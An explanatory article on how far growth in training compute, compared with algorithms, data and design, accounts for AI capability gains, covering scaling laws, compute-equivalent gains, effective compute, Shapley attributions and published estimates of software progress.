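# How far raw compute explains AI capability compared with algorithms, data and design

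## The inputs to AI capability and the dispute over them

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) arranged in layers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers run through examples and adjust each number slightly so that the output comes closer to the example. Over the past decade, developers have used vastly more computation for training, and models have become far more capable. Over the same period, developers also changed the training methods, cleaned and replaced the training data, and learned to add useful software around finished models. The dispute is over how much of the improvement comes from more computation.

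The answer matters for forecasting and regulation as well as for the companies that build the models. Forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would need, and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Both approaches depend on computation being a reasonable stand-in for capability.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of progress. Compute is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Algorithms are the training methods and the architecture, or how the network's layers fit together. Data is whatever the model learns from, including internet text, images and "synthetic" examples that other programs generate. A useful fourth input is design, which covers choices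 of architecture and the tools and procedures that developers build around a trained model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

These categories overlap. Architecture belongs to two of them. More data takes more compute to train on, so part of what looks like a compute increase is a data increase. Synthetic data uses one model's computation to produce training data for another. Finding better algorithms also takes compute. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore prefers the broad term "software progress" for anything in algorithms or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Ho thinks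 the more common name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer.

### From pretraining to use

Pretraining is the first stage of training and was for a long time by far the largest. A language model reads billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

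Post-training shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training used to add little to the total compute, but its share has been growing. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests.

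Inference is the use of the trained model. Each token the model reads or writes requires computation, so a longer answer takes more. "Reasoning" systems use this extra computation to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, which raises their success on hard problems. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during inference, rather than from larger models alone.

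### Counting training compute

Researchers estimate the compute of a pretraining run as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) popularised the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *CWM* (2025), the technical paper for an open code-writing model, explains the factor of six. As a token passes forward through the network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. Together, the two passes take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

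Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two figures together and then by six gives a training compute of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the model at 8.1 × 10^23.

The formula leaves out attention, the operation that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Under the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the total by a fraction equal to the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the network. For a network 1,600 numbers wide, the increase is about 5 percent when it reads 1,024 tokens at a time and 100 percent when it reads 19,200.

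A larger error can arise with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so N has to count only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, uses 22 billion for each token, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the active count, matching the figure in Epoch AI's table, but more than ten times as much with the total count.

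Many developers publish neither N nor D. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from public information, such as the number of chips and the length of the run, and labels each estimate by its expected accuracy. "Confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that the record for closed frontier models has become sparse since early 2025. Any study that relates compute to capability inherits these errors.

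### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its compute. The error in question is the "loss", which measures how surprised the model is by the actual next token. A loss of 1.96, for example, corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14 percent on (geometric) average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with

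L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect reader of English cannot know which of several good words a writer will pick next. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, and exponents of 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data. Those values give the following losses for models with 20 tokens per parameter.

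| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above it but brings less than half as much improvement, because the exponents are small. When size and data grow together, the part of the loss above E falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18, so halving that part takes about 49 times the compute. Equal reductions in loss therefore take increasingly large multiples of compute. Going from 0.4 above E to 0.3 takes about 5 times the compute, from 0.3 to 0.2 about 10 times, and from 0.2 to 0.1 about 49 times.

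The bottom row illustrates the shape of the curve and should not be taken as a measurement, since the largest models used in the fit had just over 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, on over four times as much text. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1 percent. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and did better on a large range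 of other tests.

Chinchilla also overturned the advice developers had been following. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times, and traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recovered it under several ways of counting parameters.

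Developers now deliberately ignore the rule. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) checked 257 base models and found a median of 210 tokens per parameter for conventional models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, and about 6,800 for those below 1 billion. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Inference takes roughly 2N operations per token, so a model that handles three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on has doubled its lifetime compute. A small model trained for longer than the rule recommends can therefore be cheaper overall. Two models with equal training compute may also be at quite different points on the curve, because one developer was trying to save compute in training and the other in use.

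### How fast compute and data have grown

Training compute for frontier language models, those among the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a factor of roughly 10,000 over the period. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

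Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly fivefold a year. Some of the money has gone on longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile.

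Estimates of data growth are less settled. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.7-fold for language models. The record is compatible with both, because the rate depends on which models are compared. From GPT-3 in May 2020, with 370 billion tokens in Epoch's table, to Qwen3 in April 2025, with 36 trillion, training data grew nearly a hundredfold, or about 2.5 times a year. By C = 6ND, if compute grows fivefold a year and data 2.5-fold, active parameters double each year. On either estimate, developers have put more of their extra compute into data than into model size.

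### Scale, methods or data

The best-known case for computation is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) wrote before the boom in language models. It draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton says researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computation eventually overtakes their programs. In chess, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go some twenty years later. Sutton describes similar histories in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical models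 beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which makes a project that treats its computing budget as fixed look misguided a few years later.

Sutton's evidence is historical and selective, and his essay contains no measurements. The early scaling laws seemed to supply them. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depended strongly on scale and only weakly on the shape of the network. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly. Epoch AI still writes of AI progress that "the story is dominated by scale".

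But the experiment on shape compared only slightly different versions of the transformer, all trained on one collection of web text. Its finding that a particular set of design choices hardly matters does not establish that methods in general hardly matter. A scaling law describes how performance improves with compute under a fixed training recipe, and a better recipe changes the law's constants. Sutton does not claim that methods hardly matter either, since search and learning are themselves methods, and researchers had to find forms of them that would scale.

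People who give methods the larger role point to cases where a model did better with equal or less compute. The cleanest example is Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with about the same compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a more recent case. Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had, but this is a guess because companies keep their methods secret. Companies also spend heavily on small experiments to find the right training recipe before a large run, which would be odd if the recipe made little difference.

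Others, including Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho relays, credit most of the gains to better training data. Even the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla fits this view, since Chinchilla did better by training on over four times as much text, though its advantage could also be credited to a better method of dividing the compute budget between model size and data. Those two models at least used the same total compute. Between most models and their successors, compute, methods and data all change at once, so researchers who want to divide the credit first try to express every change as a multiple of compute.

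## Expressing every improvement as a multiple of compute

Researchers compare a better method with a larger computing budget by asking how much extra compute the old method would have needed to do equally well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. If an old training method A reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, and a new method A' reaches the same level with C/f(C), then the gain of A' over A is f(C). For example, a method that needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP where its predecessor needed 10^24 has a gain of 4.

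For example, Chinchilla reached a slightly lower loss than Gopher. By the corrected scaling law, matching that loss at Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter would take a model and a dataset each about 52 percent larger than Gopher's, for a total of 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so its better split of compute between model size and data has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

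Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with compute C, measure how well it does with the improvement, estimate the compute C' at which an unimproved model would do as well, and report C'/C. Both models should be trained as efficiently as possible, since otherwise a badly trained baseline inflates the ratio. Usually nobody has trained an unimproved model that does exactly as well, so the result is only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so C'/C on those tests is more than 20.

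### Effective compute and the two curves

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software used, relative to an older method. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the compute the older method would need to match its performance. Readers can interpret the figure only if they know which older method is the baseline.

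Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. If the compute axis is logarithmic, the old method appears as a rising line and a better method as the same line shifted to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain, because equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples. The vertical distance is the extra capability the new method provides at the same compute.

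A single number can describe the gap between two methods only if their lines of capability against log compute are parallel. Suppose capability equals k ln C + b, where C is compute, and a new method raises b by Δb without changing k. The new method is then equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k) at every scale. This multiple depends heavily on k, the rate at which capability rises with ln C. If k were half as large, the same Δb would square the multiple, giving 25 instead of 5.

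Researchers usually assume that the lines are parallel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats capability as a function of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and acknowledges that this works only if algorithmic progress is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption because there was too little data to test it in detail. Some improvements change the slope, so their gain varies with compute and a multiplier measured at one scale can be badly wrong at another.

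### The first measurements, in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained open-source versions of the later networks and counted the FLOP each one used to reach AlexNet's 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

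AlexNet made 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed 4 passes to match AlexNet's accuracy and did half as much arithmetic per image. Together, these savings cut training compute by a factor of about 44 over seven years. Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law (the trend towards cheaper and denser chips) would have given an 11-fold improvement.

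The factor of 44 depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the later networks learn, which often raised the networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. Other tasks improved at quite different rates. In machine translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system only three years older.

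The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on the AlexNet test improved 25-fold by 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these two trends to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They meant that a developer would have had to scale up 2012 models by that much to reach the capabilities of 2018, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". The calculation is more speculative than the rest of the paper, as they acknowledged, because it applies a gain measured on one old image test to game-playing and language systems.

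Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models instead of retraining old networks. They fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Effective compute rises with the logarithm of actual compute and with the publication year, so comparing the two coefficients shows how much extra compute a year of progress is worth. They estimated that progress doubled effective compute about every nine months, or multiplied it by 2.5 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months, equivalent to eightfold to 1.4-fold growth a year.

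This interval includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, so the two studies do not conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu still think the earlier method understates progress, because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Old networks can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy (counting only the network's first guess) and every 0.7 months for 88 percent. Hernandez and Brown had checked only one harder target, and found almost the same rate as for AlexNet, 17 months instead of 16.

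The newer method has a weakness too, because it uses publication year to stand in for every improvement that the counts of FLOP and images miss. Better-chosen images therefore count as algorithmic progress. The method also assumes a constant rate of progress, because there were too few models to estimate a changing one.

### Why there is no single division of credit

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the simplest way to divide the credit between them is to compare logarithms. In Hernandez and Brown's estimate for 2012 to 2018, the 25-fold gain from algorithms is about 20 percent of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, and compute is the other 80 percent. Hernandez and Brown also found that algorithms had improved faster than Moore's law. This is consistent with compute's larger share because Moore's law covers only the hardware, and most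 of the 300,000-fold growth in compute came from developers spending more and running more chips in parallel.

These are shares of growth in the inputs. Shares of a test score are harder to define, because scores do not rise in proportion to effective compute. Scores on many tests follow an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly near zero, fastest around 50 percent and slowly again near 100. Converting the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), turns the curve into a straight line.

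Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −3, which is a score of 5 percent. More compute adds 3 to the log-odds and better software adds 1, bringing them to 1, which is a score of 73 percent. The total gain is 68 percentage points, but each improvement's share of it depends on which comes first.

| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to software |
|---|---|---|
| Software first, then compute | 61 | 7 |
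| Compute first, then software | 45 | 23 |
| Average of the two | 53 | 15 |

The same software adds 7 points if it comes first, because the model is still on the flat bottom of the curve, and 23 if it comes last, because compute has already brought the model to the steep middle. The order can also have the opposite effect. If the model had started at 50 percent, the software would have added 23 points by coming first and only 3 by coming last.

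The Shapley decomposition, from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. The shares always add up to the total, and causes that have the same effect get equal shares. Here it gives software 15 of the 68 points, or 22 percent. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show the order in which events happened or whether the causes could have occurred separately.

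A counterfactual contribution measures how much lower the score would have been without one of the causes. Without the software, the score would have been 50 percent instead of 73, which is 23 points lower, or 34 percent of the improvement. Without the compute, it would have been 12 percent, which is 61 points lower, or 90 percent of the improvement. The two contributions add up to 124 percent because much of the improvement needed both causes. Software's share is therefore 25 percent of the growth in log-odds, but 22 percent of the gain in score by the Shapley method and 34 percent by the counterfactual. Someone who wants to know what a freeze on compute would have prevented needs the counterfactual, and the other two measures would mislead them.

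Erdil and Besiroglu applied the Shapley method to pairs of well-known image models. The share credited to algorithms varied greatly from pair to pair, even with the same method and dataset.

| Earlier and later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. That is a reasonable average, but the variation around it matters more. Algorithms contributed most in the early years and compute in the later ones, so algorithms will have a larger share in a study that starts in 2012 than in one that starts with ResNeXt-101. Measuring in log-odds instead of accuracy changes the shares by only a few percentage points.

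Improvements can also interact. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four design changes made since 2017. When they measured the changes one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.55. When they reversed all four together, the combined gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 when measured from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest that removing one part from a system designed around it does extra damage. If so, combining the results of separate ablations will exaggerate the contribution of software.

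Researchers can occasionally test directly how modern algorithms would have performed with older compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques to it. The error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. Karpathy also tried a small version of a modern vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network, and it performed poorly. These results show that better software helped even with the compute of 1989, but that some software needed more compute to be useful.

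### Improvements that fit the measure badly

The definition assumes that the old method would eventually catch up if it had enough compute, but sometimes it never does. Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with VGG-11, a later and larger network. VGG-11 needed about 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by this measure it was less efficient, with a gain of 0.72. But VGG-11 went on to reach 87 percent accuracy, while AlexNet as they trained it stopped at 79 percent. At any target above 79 percent, VGG-11's gain over that version of AlexNet is infinite or, as Gundlach and colleagues prefer, undefined.

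Hernandez and Brown accept that their factor of 44 leaves out this kind of progress. It measures the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet's performance after 2012, but not the advance made by AlexNet itself, which did what no earlier system had done. They guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A comparison with brute-force search would give an astronomical number. They recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases, which is sensible because a gain of 10^30 mostly reflects how weak the baseline is.

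The gain can also be large on one task and absent on another. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training a language model on examples of people following instructions and then on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this training produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many others. An average of these numbers would mean little. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an improvement with a gain of 5 on one test is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training compute tends to help with almost everything.

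The choice of measure can erase a gain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their progress by pretraining loss, which can be measured in the same way for very different models. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A new reinforcement-learning technique that made a model a far better programmer would therefore have a gain of exactly 1 by pretraining loss, and perhaps a very large one on a programming test.

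Some methods mainly stop training from failing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5 percent, although a good schedule makes training much more reliable. Hernandez and Brown could not get one network, ShuffleNet, to learn at all without batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. If a method makes no difference to small runs but prevents large ones from collapsing, its gain as a multiple of compute is about 1 for the small runs and undefined for the large ones.

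These studies usually count only the compute used in the successful final run, so they can easily miss the benefit of a method that makes training fail less often. If half of all runs failed at the very end and had to start again, a developer would need two attempts on average. A method that prevented those failures would halve the total compute needed, but its measured gain would still be 1, meaning no improvement. Counting only the final run can also overstate a gain. The 44-fold figure for EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the AlexNet comparison, leaves out the compute spent on the automated search through possible architectures that produced much of its design.

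Some methods save time without reducing FLOP. For example, FlashAttention, a faster way for chips to carry out the transformer's attention step, shortens training and saves energy, but its gain is again 1. It is still valuable because a developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline can fit more FLOP into the same run. The extra FLOP are recorded as growth in compute, even though better software made them possible. The same is true of any software that keeps chips busier.

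Measuring cost in dollars would capture these savings, but it would also capture lower prices for chips and cloud computing, so it could not separate software from hardware as counting FLOP is meant to do. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, cut the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image model, from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years.

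### Efficiency and capability

Many of these difficulties come from using one number for two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains lower the compute needed for something that was already possible, while capability gains extend what AI can do. On the graph with two parallel lines, these are the horizontal and vertical distances between the lines, so either can be calculated from the other. But once the old method hits a ceiling, the compute saved on easy tasks can't be used to work out how much the old method would need for hard ones.

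Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the distinction precise for AI that does AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of research it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Earlier models of AI progress combined the two in a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

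In Tadepalli's model the tasks depend on one another, so the ones AI cannot do limit how much the others add to research output. With the degree of dependence Tadepalli uses, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises output to no more than about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI is highly capable but so inefficient that the available compute can do only as much work as the human staff, automating more tasks can at most double output, because the same compute is spread over more of them. The figure of six depends on how easily Tadepalli assumes one task can make up for another, but progress in both capability and efficiency is necessary for any value in the range Tadepalli considers.

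The compute in this model is inference compute, which runs the automated researchers. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean inference compute multiplied by efficiency, which differs from the effective training compute defined above. The two are connected because Tadepalli takes the rate of efficiency progress from studies of how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. That rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the results, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

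## How fast software progress has been, from records of past models

Nearly every published rate of software progress comes from observation rather than experiment. Researchers record the training compute, performance and release date of existing models, then work out how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones' performance. They calculate a yearly rate from these records in two main ways.

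The simpler method is to choose a score and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's accuracy, but they retrained the models, whereas this method uses records of past models. Researchers plot the logarithm of each record-setting model's compute against its date, and the slope of the line gives the rate of progress. Anson Ho, who reviewed the field for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes little about how performance depends on compute, but it uses only the few models that set a record.

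The other way, which Ho calls "fancy statistics", is to fit a formula with both compute and date to all the models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. This gets more out of scarce data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the formula.

### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The usual starting point for language models is a study of the second kind. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for the same purpose. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each term shrink with time:

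L = (A/N^a) e^(−pt) + (B/D^b) e^(−qt).

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The fitted constants p and q measure how fast the loss falls when size and data stay the same. Dividing p by a gives the growth rate of "effective parameters", and dividing q by b gives the growth rate of effective data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates. Most versions of the formula leave out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the records were too noisy to estimate it.

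Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives the improvement as threefold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, found a bug in its code, but fixing it changed little.

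The study's most quoted number is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. This is about 14.4 halvings, which would take 9.6 years at one every eight months, roughly matching the period. But because halvings compound, the gain depends heavily on the halving time. Over the same 9.6 years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 270, and one of 4.5 months would give about 50 million. Ho and colleagues call the calculation a naive extrapolation and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000 or even 10,000. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

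Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Together, the two trends increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, with physical compute accounting for 58 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The Shapley method gives scale a larger role. Ho and colleagues applied it to pairs of models, some of which appear below, and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and datasets and the rest to algorithms. The recurrent network (RNN) is an older design that reads text one word at a time, and the LSTM is a refined version of it.

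| Earlier and later model | Larger models and datasets | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The formula behind this table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so the decline in their share doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed. For two models a year apart, the formula counts one year of algorithmic progress, however much the developer scaled up in between. The share fell because spending on compute rose sharply. When Ho and colleagues let the rate of algorithmic progress change at a chosen date, they found it was slightly faster after every date they tried except 2017, when it was much faster. They had too few models to detect a modest change.

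They also estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 over its predecessors, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals about two years of progress at the average rate.

The study covers only pretraining. It cannot separate better methods from better training text, since either would lower the number of tokens a model needs. Its "algorithmic progress" is therefore software progress in the sense used here.

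### Estimates from benchmark scores

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can write a program or solve a physics problem. Tests of those skills, however, become useless within a year or two as models reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has a capability and each test has a difficulty, and the expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Many models took several tests, so the models that took the tests in between link an easy test from 2019 to a hard one from 2025. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

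The paper estimates the rate of software progress from this scale using the straight-line relation described earlier, C = k ln F + b, where C is now capability and F is training compute. Estimating the slope k requires models that differ in compute but not in software. Meta's Llama models are suitable because each generation came in several sizes trained in much the same way. Three generations, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168. The paper then uses k to calculate b, which measures software quality, from each frontier model's capability and compute. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

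The paper also tries several alternatives, and they disagree a good deal.

| Method | Fall in required compute per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, models with the best software | 9× | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models together, models with the best software | 3.5× | 2.6 to 4.8 |
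| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7 to 40 |
| Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2 to 400 |

Most of the disagreement comes from k, which is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an answer of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and an answer of 20. The paper finds no good reason for the difference. A lower k also makes b appear to rise faster, because if compute adds less capability, more of the observed improvement is attributed to software.

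The estimates from all models together are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the software's effect to compute and is too steep. Adding release date to the regression is meant to correct this. It lowers the implied k from 0.22 to about 0.12 and raises the estimate from around 3 to 20. But compute and release date rise together so closely that the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The narrow interval of 2.6 to 4.8 doesn't show that pooling all models is more reliable, because it reflects the number of models and leaves out the error in k that pooling introduces.

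The last row shows the problem with measuring progress by the least compute used to reach a given capability. The paper sorted models into narrow bands of capability and fitted a line to the models that set new lows for compute in each band. Two neighbouring bands gave estimates of 400-fold and 300-fold progress a year, while the two highest bands gave twofold. Short gaps between releases can produce far more extreme estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

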